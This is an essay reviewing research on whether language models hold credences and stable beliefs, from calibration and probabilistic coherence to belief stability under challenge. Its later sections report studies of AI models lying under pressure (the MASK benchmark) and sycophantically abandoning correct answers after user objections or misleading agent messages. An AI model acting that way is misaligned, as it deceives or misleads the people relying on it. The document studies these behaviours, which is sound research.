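Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, with no tokens discarded, may be a privileged setting. Developers normally train models at that temperature. For each token in the training text, the training rule penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the text continues with "no" 70% of the time, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. The average penalty would be 0.68 with the temperature-0.5 figure and 0.63 with the temperature-2 figure. The penalty is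 lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency, so its temperature-1 probabilities are its best estimates.

A model's probabilities are estimates of how a text will continue, which may differ from estimates about a mill. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities also doubts that the raw size of a probability means much. He imagines a model trained to put 99% of its probability on the nonsense words "foo" and "bar" at every step and to spread the last 1% over ordinary words. A sampler that threw out the nonsense would produce nearly normal text, and Shiller sees no reason to deny this model the kinds of thought we would grant an ordinary one. The example is a reason not to read a single token's probability as confidence. It is a weaker objection to reading a 70/30 split between "no" and "yes" that way, because the last 1% could still contain the two words in the same ratio.

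In practice, an outsider who counts a model's answers also can't always choose the temperature setting that Keeling and Street recommend. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen recent models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, and the services they used for GPT-5.6 and Claude did not accept a temperature setting.

### What the model may be uncertain about

A model might be unsure how a text about the mill will continue because the evidence in its training text doesn't establish the date. That would be uncertainty about the world, which is what a credence is supposed to measure.

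A model's spread of answers might reflect uncertainty about who is speaking rather than a degree of belief. Shiller describes a model trained mostly on libertarian writing, with some socialist writing mixed in. It usually completes "taxation is" with "theft" and occasionally with "just". To predict well, the model has to represent both kinds of author, which it can do without endorsing either. The split reflects how often each kind appears. Shiller compares this to predicting what share of students will choose each option on a college admission test. Someone certain of every right answer could still put 30% on a popular mistake.

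Shiller extends the point to chatbots. Models often state an answer confidently even though resampling produces different ones, which some researchers treat as a failure to express uncertainty. Shiller suggests that the model may be unsure what the assistant it portrays will say, while portraying an assistant who is sure. This explanation seems better suited to opinions than to facts. If a model firmly represented the date of the mill, and represented the assistant as knowledgeable and honest, it would have little reason to be unsure what the assistant would say. One could test the explanation by naming the speaker. Telling the model that a libertarian wrote the sentence should nearly eliminate "just". But if the model is unsure of the date of the mill, attributing that answer to a truthful historian should leave the split largely intact.

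The split may also be a blend of views the model absorbed from many authors. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested this with 120 small simulated societies. Each had 5, 15 or 25 authors with consistent opinions about the order of items from a set of 200. We can picture the items as tennis players ranked by height. The authors in each society wrote 101,000 short texts in an artificial language, and the researchers trained a new model on each collection. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and took the model's probability for the missing word as its degree of belief.

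When more than two thirds of the authors could express a view, the probability the model assigned to a view was typically within 0.10 to 0.15 of the share of authors who held it. When no author could express a view, the model still often strongly favoured one side. Betz and Richardson caution that their artificial language is far simpler than the text used to train commercial models, but the result shows that training can turn disagreement among authors into a probability in one model.

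Blending authors' opinions can produce contradictions that no single author accepts. Suppose three authors rank Ann, Bea and Cal by height, tallest first. One says Ann, then Bea, then Cal; another says Bea, Cal, Ann; and the third says Cal, Ann, Bea. Two say Ann is taller than Bea, two say Bea is taller than Cal, and two say Cal is taller than Ann. A model that believed whatever most authors said would hold three beliefs that can't all be true. Betz and Richardson found that some models broke as many as one in five of the constraints tested, and that models tended to break more constraints when the authors' combined opinions also broke more (a correlation of 0.54).

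The three figures of two thirds are, however, consistent as credences. Someone who knew that one of the three authors was right, but had no idea which, ought to have those credences. Betz and Richardson count them as a violation because they use a stricter rule from fuzzy logic, under which the two lowest of the three figures may not add up to more than 1. Probability theory requires only that all three add up to no more than 2, and these add up to exactly 2. A poll of consistent authors can therefore look like a coherent set of credences.

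The difference should show up in how the figure responds to evidence. If seven of the ten histories of the village copied their date from one book, a careful reader would count them as a single source, while a poll would still count seven votes. Betz and Richardson found some evidence that models can do more than poll. They had each model write out what followed from the sentences it favoured, then trained it on the results. In one group of societies, this cut the rate of violations from about 15% to under 4%. Their follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), reports that this kind of training also brings a model's degrees of belief closer to the rules of probability.

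### How well the spread predicts accuracy

A spread of answers could be a useful guide to the truth whatever its origin. A source of probabilities is *calibrated* if, for example, things it gives a 70% chance turn out true 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration for answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence, and checked how often that meaning was correct. They covered more than 650 combinations of model, prompt style and question set, with trivia and mathematics questions and models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

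Base models, which have been trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and this held for even the smallest. Nakkiran and colleagues trace this to the training rule. If a model gave its most likely answer a 70% probability but was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from every wording of that answer, and training should produce such an easy improvement. To make this adjustment, the model must in effect have an estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. They tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted it well were also better calibrated.

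The explanation predicts that when a question needs working out, an answer's share of the samples will not match its chance of being right, and the tests confirmed this. When base models wrote a chain of thought for school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right even though its share was well below 100%. An answer with a 70% share could therefore be almost certain to be right. In the question about 1,003, the 70% is only the chance that the model goes on to try 17, so a credence of 0.7 would describe the model poorly.

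Later training can also break the link. Many of the models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family, a version trained on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further to favour responses that raters preferred did not. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, favours eliminating the spread even when the question remains uncertain. Suppose "no" has a 70% chance of being right and a right answer earns one point. Always answering "no" earns 0.7 points on average, while answering "no" in 70% of runs and "yes" in the rest earns only 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes changing the reward so that the spread of meanings becomes calibrated.

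Good calibration is a reason to trust the spread as an indicator, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a credence. Calibration is measured over many questions, so a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated wherever it rains on 30% of days. Keeling and Street cite a related warning from computer scientists that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

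### Answers with no spread

A person who has a credence of 0.7 that the answer is "no" and wants to be right should also answer "no" every time, so a real credence need not produce any spread. Cui and Yu (2025) found in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that some models behave roughly this way even at temperature 1, and that researchers can misread the result.

Researchers re-examined a method that psychologists use to discover a person's *prior*, meaning their credences before seeing any evidence. The experimenter reports, for example, 7 heads in 10 tosses of a coin and asks how many heads to expect in 100. A computer then simulates ten tosses of a coin with the bias implied by the answer, the experimenter reports the new result, and the cycle repeats. If each answer is a random draw from the person's credences about the coin, the distribution of answers eventually matches the prior.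 When earlier researchers applied this method to a language model, its answers piled up at 0 and 100 heads, as if its prior were that every coin lands either always heads or always tails.

Cui and Yu showed that a model with no such assumption could give the same result. Suppose it always multiplies the reported number by ten, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The simulated results drift until one happens to be 0 or 10 heads out of 10. After that the model predicts 0 or 100, and every later result is the same. Changing the starting point would reveal this, because a chain that begins at 7 heads ends at all heads 70% of the time and one that begins at 2 heads only 20% of the time, whereas a true prior would give the same distribution of results from any start.

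GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point almost exactly as the multiplying rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same pattern from every starting point. On a second task, estimating how long a man of a given age will live, all six models tested reached the same pattern wherever they started. These models are old and there were only two tasks, but the contrast shows that one model can answer almost deterministically on one subject and variably on another.

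This complicates inferring credences from samples. If a model answers "70" in every run, counting answers suggests it is certain that 100 flips will give exactly 70 heads. Yet even someone who knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time should give that outcome a probability of only about 9%. More recently, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the probabilities of various share price movements, and 95% of its answers were identical across five passes. A model that answers "0.40" all five times reports doubt through that number, even though its answers don't vary.

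### Whether the numbers obey the rules of probability

A person's credences should follow the rules of probability. If their credence in rain is 0.7, their credence in no rain should be 0.3. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models follow such rules, asking each model for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and their combinations. For any events A and B, for example, the probability of A plus the probability of "B without A" should equal the probability of "A or B". The models' answers deviated from the rules in much the same pattern as people's do, though larger models' answers deviated less.

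Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, may be pulling every estimate toward 0.5. If the coherent figures are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B without A" and 0.5 for "A or B", and a model's output for each is 0.8 times that figure plus 0.1, its outputs will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5. The first two then add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the models do this, incoherent reports can come from coherent underlying credences.

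Andrews and Sarkar applied a stricter test to newer models. They treated stated probabilities as betting odds and calculated whether someone could place a set of bets that was sure to make a profit, called a *Dutch book*. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that such a set exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a share's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges together. If each bet paid $1, a gambler could buy the separate bets for about 78 cents, sell the combined bet for about 82 cents and keep the difference whatever the share did.

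Andrews and Sarkar asked each model 14 related questions about a share, each in a separate session. They then calculated how far at least one of the 14 figures would have to move to make the set coherent. The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the fifteen models, and almost 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst. Averaging repeated answers made GPT-OSS-120B's figures only slightly more coherent, so chance in the sampling was not the main cause of the incoherence. Context mattered much more. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the figures less coherent, and asking all 14 questions at once made them almost perfectly coherent.

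*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities from separate conversations often break the rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue. Coherence within a dialogue is not enough to show that a model has a credence of 0.7, because the model can use arithmetic to fit new figures to the earlier ones without having a settled opinion. Coherence between separate conversations would be better evidence, because only the weights could make those figures consistent.

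Credences should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds on a statement are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Someone with odds of 7 to 3 against an early mill, who finds a document four times as likely to exist if the mill came later, should move to 28 to 3 against, or about 90% confidence in the later date. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models depart from this rule under several methods of giving them evidence. The updates were nearly Bayesian for some methods, but for others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models update inaccurately when they answer without writing out their reasoning, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines whether their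 probabilities drift as their own answers accumulate.

The rule-of-thumb updates often led to better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so calculating with them correctly carries the errors forward. The result may also mean that the models draw on information that the measured probabilities leave out, so that those probabilities capture only part of the models' view.

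Failing these tests doesn't show that a model has no credences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. But a figure that changes when someone mentions a phone battery is hard to regard as the model's credence, since a slightly different prompt would have produced another figure with just as much reason to count as its credence. On Keeling and Street's account, a credence must also help explain what its holder does. Stated probabilities have some support on this point, because they can predict a model's decisions well.

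## Whether one belief can predict many different answers

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has roughly a 30% chance of kidney disease. The doctor might say "25%" to one colleague and "about a third" to another, call the disease "somewhat unlikely" in a letter, order a test for it anyway, and turn down an even-money bet that the patient has it. One opinion could explain all of these responses. Statisticians would call that opinion a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that each observation reflects with some error, or noise.

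If a language model's belief is a latent variable, its answers can vary from run to run while the belief stays the same. But this defence of stable belief is compatible with any answers unless we specify how the belief and the answers should be related. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose and test such a relation. Following interpretationism, they ask how well one attributed belief predicts what a model does.

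### One number per case

Smolin and Wilder assign each case a number, z, between 0 and 1. If the case is a patient, z is the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For every yes-or-no choice, such as whether to screen the patient, they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0

Here a = 1 means the model chooses the action, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each question has its own α, which sets how readily the model chooses the action, and its own β, which sets how sharply that choice depends on z.

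The equation is easier to follow in odds. To get the odds that the model recommends screening, raise the odds of disease to the power β and multiply by e^α. Suppose e^α is 4 and β is 2. When z is 20%, the odds of disease are 1 to 4, so the odds of screening are 4 × (1/4)², or 1 to 4, and the model recommends screening in 20% of runs. It does so in half of runs when z is one third and in 80% when z is one half. This model's threshold is one third, but how often it recommends screening changes gradually around that point. With the same threshold and a β of 10, it would recommend screening in 0.1% of runs at a z of 20% and in 99.9% at a z of one half.

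β must be positive because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number can encode any behaviour if there are no restrictions. For instance, the first sixteen binary digits of z could list a model's answers to sixteen yes-or-no questions. Such a z would "predict" every answer but mean nothing. When β is positive, a higher z has to make the model more willing to screen the patient, to bet on the disease, and so on for every choice, as a stronger belief would.

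Another assumption fixes the scale of z. When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers should average to z. The equations also treat a model's answers to different questions about a case as independent given z, so z has to account for everything those answers have in common.

### Nine models and sixteen questions

The test used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model read a profile of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

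Each model answered sixteen prompts about every case, at temperature 1, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Three prompts asked how likely something was. One asked for a number, one for a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and one for a choice among ranges. The other thirteen asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve posed four decision problems in three ways each. For example, a model might have to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, or decide whether to take a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. In all three versions, someone who wants the best average result should say yes when the probability is above 20%.

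Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from most of the cases. In the remaining cases, they inferred z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ordering 1.

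The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing more flexible curves barely improved the predictions. Replacing z with two latent numbers also barely improved them, which is some evidence that the answers reflect a single degree of belief, at least on these questions.

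In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder checked whether the predictions would carry over to unfamiliar questions. They fitted the equation to two ways of posing the decisions, in two of the domains, and then predicted answers to the remaining version in the remaining domain. The predictions still ordered the strongest models' answers almost perfectly, but lost much of their accuracy for weaker models. A statistical program can often learn a model's habits from examples, so success with unfamiliar questions is better evidence that z works like a belief.

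In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave when used to make the same predictions. So simply asking a model for a probability can be a good way to measure its belief, even though the number would differ somewhat on another run.

Suppose a model says an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 33%. Smolin and Wilder allow that these seemingly conflicting answers may still reflect the same z, if the model reliably refuses such bets below, say, 70% and accepts them above. They found this sort of pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. Such effects had largely disappeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest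 model whose thresholds they plotted, and its thresholds were also closest to the ones in the instructions.

The high scores could also arise without a lasting belief. If sixteen competent doctors each answered one of the sixteen questions about every patient, without consulting one another, they would all judge an elderly diabetic to be at higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old. One number per patient would therefore predict their answers well, and that number would describe how risky the patient looks to any competent reader. Sixteen runs of a model might agree for the same reason, with each run working out the risk afresh.

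### How much the sampled reasoning matters

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment holds the facts of a case fixed while the model's reasoning varies. They took 30 cases from each domain and two models of middling strength or below, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, the model wrote five separate stretches of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being asked for a number. They then asked for a probability five times from each of these prefixes, for a total of 750 stated probabilities per model in each domain.

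The prefix typically explained about half of the variance in the probabilities stated for a case, so about half lay between branches and half within them. Suppose the stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a variance of 100. The averages for the different prefixes would then have a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would repeated answers from any one prefix. This result falls between the example of 1,003, where the branch explains all of the variation, and the mill example, where it explains none.

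In a larger version, the models wrote twenty prefixes per case and answered all sixteen questions after each one. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers in one branch and used it to predict the other answers, either in that branch or in another branch on the same case. Predictions across branches were usually still well above chance, but predictions within the same branch were generally better, sometimes much better.

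These two findings are compatible because concordance compares one case with another. If a model's risk estimates range across branches from 5% to 15% for one patient and from 50% to 70% for a second, the estimates from any one branch are enough to predict which patient the model is more likely to screen. But predicting a decision that depends on whether the second patient's risk is above 60% requires knowing which branch the model is in.

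The advantage of same-branch evidence also shows that the example of the sixteen doctors doesn't explain all of the agreement. The patient's details are identical in both branches, so the extra agreement must come from the reasoning text. But that text is in the prompt for all sixteen questions and may contain a remark such as "the overall risk looks low". The answers could agree because each one follows that remark, much as sixteen doctors would agree more closely after reading the same colleague's notes.

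### When statements and choices come apart

Several other studies have found that what a model says about probabilities is a poor guide to what it does. In an early example, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues compared a model's "stated answer" with its "revealed belief", using open models available in May 2024. When asked for the chance that a fair die lands on a given face, the larger models almost always picked the right answer. But when the models had to complete a text ending "The die lands on face", their next-token probabilities were uneven and usually favoured 1. Mentioning an earlier roll shifted the probabilities again, even though the text said that roll made no difference.

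"Revealed belief" is a questionable name for these probabilities. A novelist who knows that dice are fair may still make most fictional dice land on six, and a model completing a text about a die may likewise favor one face without believing that the die is biased. The stated answers weren't always better. When the text said that the result was even, the models gave odd faces almost no probability in their completions but often answered the direct question incorrectly. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a related mismatch between the choice probabilities a model states and those implied by its choices. It suggests that models may be unable to put the implied probabilities into words, just as people struggle to say exactly how strongly they prefer something.

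Bets seem a fairer test, since a bet should depend on what the bettor believes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models about future events and then had them bet on the same events at market odds. At best, a model bet on the side its stated belief favoured 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Yet each model's bets under two different goals mostly agreed with each other, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90. The bets may therefore have depended on something stable that the belief question didn't measure. This could be the market's probability, which appeared in the betting prompt and could have changed the model's view.

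*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* sets out a stricter test. If a stated probability sums up everything a model has worked out about whether a patient is ill, then the model's diagnosis should add no information about the illness beyond that probability. The researchers asked four models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, on four medical tasks. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed, because the diagnoses contained information about the patients that the stated probabilities lacked.

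The failures were mostly small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5%, on average, for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Noise could explain these reductions. If the stated probability is a slightly inaccurate reading of the model's belief, the decision provides a second reading, and the two together predict the illness better than one alone. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using z, inferred from all sixteen answers, and found little information beyond z in capable models. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and measures, but it points to an error in the stated probability rather than the absence of a belief.

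A choice also depends on what the chooser cares about. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to diagnose it at any probability above 10%. A model that says "30%" and then diagnoses the illness may be weighing the errors in this way. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred from models' stated probabilities and diagnoses the weightings of errors that would best explain them. The models were fairly consistent with these weightings but bad at describing them or adopting different ones on request.

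The results in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are harder to explain away, because the prompt states the scoring rules. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a stated number of points, and declining to answer scores zero. With a penalty of ten points, a model that is 70% sure should decline, since answering would score −2.3 on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 10). It should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty reached 100 points. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. At penalties of ten points or more, it made the choice that would score best on average given its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

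Smolin and Wilder's equation can describe a model that always answers, by giving that choice a very large α. But then z has no effect on the choice, because the model would answer regardless of what it believed. The stated confidence might still guide other choices. These results count against the assumption that a belief that predicts screening decisions will also guide what the model does when it is unsure of its own answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have an ingrained tendency to answer, and they acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match its real uncertainty.

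Good choices don't prove that a model has a belief behind them either. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for choosing well on problems with known probabilities. The models' choices improved, but the probabilities they stated did not. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training may have taught a shortcut from evidence to action. They also found that some mismatches between probability and choice are plain mistakes. When they gave GPT-5.5 the probability and turned its reasoning off, it chose the wrong action in more than a tenth of cases. With moderate reasoning, it reliably chose the right one.

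### Consistency as a condition for lying

Researchers who study lying need to know what a model believes, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressed models to make false statements about matters such as the US poverty rate and compared these with what the models said without pressure. To establish what a model believed, they asked it a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no matters, they added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief and didn't count what it said under pressure as a lie.

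This procedure turns the stability premise into a practical rule by measuring stability across both repeated runs and rewording. The rule is strict. If a model has a 90% chance of giving the same answer to each of five questions, and the errors are independent, it will give that answer all five times only 59% of the time. Under Smolin and Wilder's approach, an occasional different answer would count as noise around a fairly strong belief. The strictness suits Ren and colleagues' purpose because it makes them less likely to accuse a model of lying when it was only unsure. A model answering at random would still pass about 6% of the time.

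Larger models passed the checks more often, which matches the trend Smolin and Wilder found with a different method. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied. Its replies agreed with their verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence that the recorded beliefs were more than an artefact of the questions, although a model could also reach the right verdict by checking its earlier statement against the facts.

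### Prediction and possession

A sceptic can accept all of these predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. A spreadsheet could calculate each patient's risk and apply sixteen rules to the result. That one number would predict the spreadsheet's answers perfectly. If such predictability were enough for belief, the spreadsheet would believe that the patient is ill, which few people would say.

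Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could take this position, and they don't claim to settle what belief requires. They reply that z does more than fit the data. It has the simple relations to different kinds of behaviour that a belief should have, it meets conditions from decision theory, and it predicts answers in new domains and to new kinds of question. They argue that when a model meets these conditions, efforts to detect deception or to explain its decisions in terms of belief are more likely to succeed. The hypothesis could also have failed, as it largely did for the weaker models. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, report a failure in a related case, where no single set of values reproduces models' judgments of how much a person would pay for various items. In the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder goes a little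 further than the joint paper and calls it reasonable to describe language models as having many such cognitive characteristics.

How far the reply succeeds depends on the account of belief. An interpretationist can treat the predictions as direct evidence of belief, and can say that the spreadsheet differs from a language model because its one number explains such a narrow range of behaviour. But sixteen related questions about a patient are also a narrow range, and Smolin and Wilder say their method still needs testing beyond one-off decisions. A representationalist would want to find a state inside the network that plays the role of z, which these experiments don't look for. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current methods of looking inside models are too fragile to settle whether models have beliefs, and that such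 research should start from behaviour. On that view, z is also useful to the representationalist, because it specifies what an internal state would have to explain.

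## Whether beliefs survive challenge and further text

Suppose a chatbot has told a user that the village mill was built after 1700. The user might reply "I don't think that's right", or might describe a map from 1690 with a mill on it. The map is evidence, and the model should take it into account. The remark alone adds very little, because disagreement is a reason for doubt only if the person disagreeing is likely to know the answer. A model that drops its answer whenever someone objects never believed it firmly. A stable belief should change with evidence and otherwise stay the same. Schwitzgebel's definition of belief\* makes the same exception for new evidence.

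A model can give the same answer on every run and still abandon it when challenged. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 factual questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all thirty runs. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after seeing other AI agents agree on Palis.

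Xu and colleagues also found that models kept a correct answer more often when they reliably answered related questions. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and scored how reliably a model answered the whole group. Among facts that a model always got right on its own, messages from other agents pointing to a wrong answer reduced accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points for the top 35% by this score, and by 23 to 29 points for the bottom 35%. In a related study of 26 models, *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found that the less an answer shifts when neutral text surrounds the question, the more likely it is to be correct.

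### Leitgeb's stability theory

Formal epistemology makes precise the idea that a belief depends on related beliefs. The simplest way to get from credence to belief is to set a threshold, say 90%, and count anything more probable than that as believed. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, and lotteries are a problem for it. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. The threshold then commits a person to believing of each ticket that it will lose, even though the person knows that one will win.

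The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory asks for more than a high probability. A belief P must also stay above the threshold t on the supposition of anything the agent doesn't reject, where rejecting something means believing it false:

Pr(P | x) > t for every x that the agent does not reject

Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P supposing that x is true. In the lottery, let x be "the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2". Nothing distinguishes this pair of tickets from any other, so someone who rejected x would have to reject the same claim about every pair, which would leave no ticket to win. The person therefore can't reject x. But if x is true, ticket 1 has only a 50% chance of losing, so the person doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, despite being 99% sure that it will.

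Leitgeb's theory also separates a belief from a strong hunch. Suppose a historian is 92% sure that the mill came after 1700 but has not ruled out a 1690 map showing a mill, which would cut that figure to 10%. On this theory, the historian doesn't yet believe that the mill came after 1700. To believe it, they would also have to be ready to reject the possibility of such a map. This standard is demanding because a single open possibility can disqualify a belief.

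### A graded version for language models

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replace the all-or-nothing requirement with a score. The *graded stability* of a belief is the share of the other unrejected propositions under which it stays above the threshold:

γ(P) = (number of unrejected x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of unrejected x)

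If a model does not reject 20 other propositions, and its belief in P stays above the threshold given 17 of them, γ is 0.85. Two beliefs can have equal probability but different stability. For example, a model might assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rate "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on three subjects: where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Each subject had true statements, false ones and invented ones such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model ought to suspend judgment. They trained a probe to classify statements as "true", "false" or "neither" from a model's activations, and counted those classified as "true" as believed and those classified as "false"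 as rejected. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements. To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained another probe to classify the whole sentence.

Dies and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's beliefs and took the median across the 12 models. The median was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words, so most models' typical belief would fail Leitgeb's strict standard. A statement's probability alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The rest was not random, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. Dies and colleagues caution that every model was tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe. The agreement may therefore come from features of the statements or the measurement, rather than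 from how beliefs fit together inside each model.

The second probe's training labels add to this worry. Whenever x was true or invented, "Given x, P" had the same label as P alone, even if x had nothing to do with P. A probe that had learned this rule perfectly would give nearly every true belief a score close to 1. A score of 0.71 may therefore show mainly how often an extra sentence, usually an irrelevant one, disturbs the reading of P. This kind of fragility matters for a system that takes in a lot of text, but it differs from the historian's problem with the map, because the map would have been real evidence. The size of the scores also depends on how Pr(P | x) is estimated. Another method pushed them towards 1, though it ranked the beliefs in a broadly similar order.

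Dies and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They paired beliefs that had nearly equal probability but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true or false, and then challenged the answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They measured movement as the average change, up or down, in the probability of the original answer. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.92, then 0.85, the movement would be about 0.05.

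In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable belief of each pair moved more on average. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. Movement back towards the original answer also counts, so the model had not necessarily abandoned a belief that moved more. The consistent direction suggests that the stability scores are related to how models respond to challenge, but they would be a poor guide to whether a model will keep a particular answer.

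### Pushback without evidence

Researchers often use remarks like "I'm not convinced" to test models for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But a model may change its answer even without such a remark, because each answer is a new random draw. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate the effect of the remark from this random variation. They replayed conversations in which a model had already answered, asking for the answer again with and without one added line from the user. The effect of the line is the difference in how often the answer changed. They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven commercial models, most of them with extended reasoning turned off.

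Huang and Zhang asked models whether the narrator's conduct in 240 short stories was wrong or acceptable, sampling each model's verdict on each story 21 times. They then tested how the models responded to a fairly confident contrary opinion from the user. Its effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. Variation across runs therefore predicts instability under challenge, at least in these models. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a minimum standard that fits this pattern, namely that a model should not defer to users more often when it is more confident.

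A contrary opinion could still change a verdict that had been unanimous across samples. Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable in all 21 samples to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but changed its verdict to "wrong" after one contrary opinion. Across the stories on which its verdicts had been unanimous, the contrary opinion increased how often it changed its verdict by 17.5 points. The contrary opinion did not shift Claude Opus 5's verdicts, even on stories where its own samples were divided.

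Which models hold their views most firmly depends on the kind of pushback. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often after a contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that stated no opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated.

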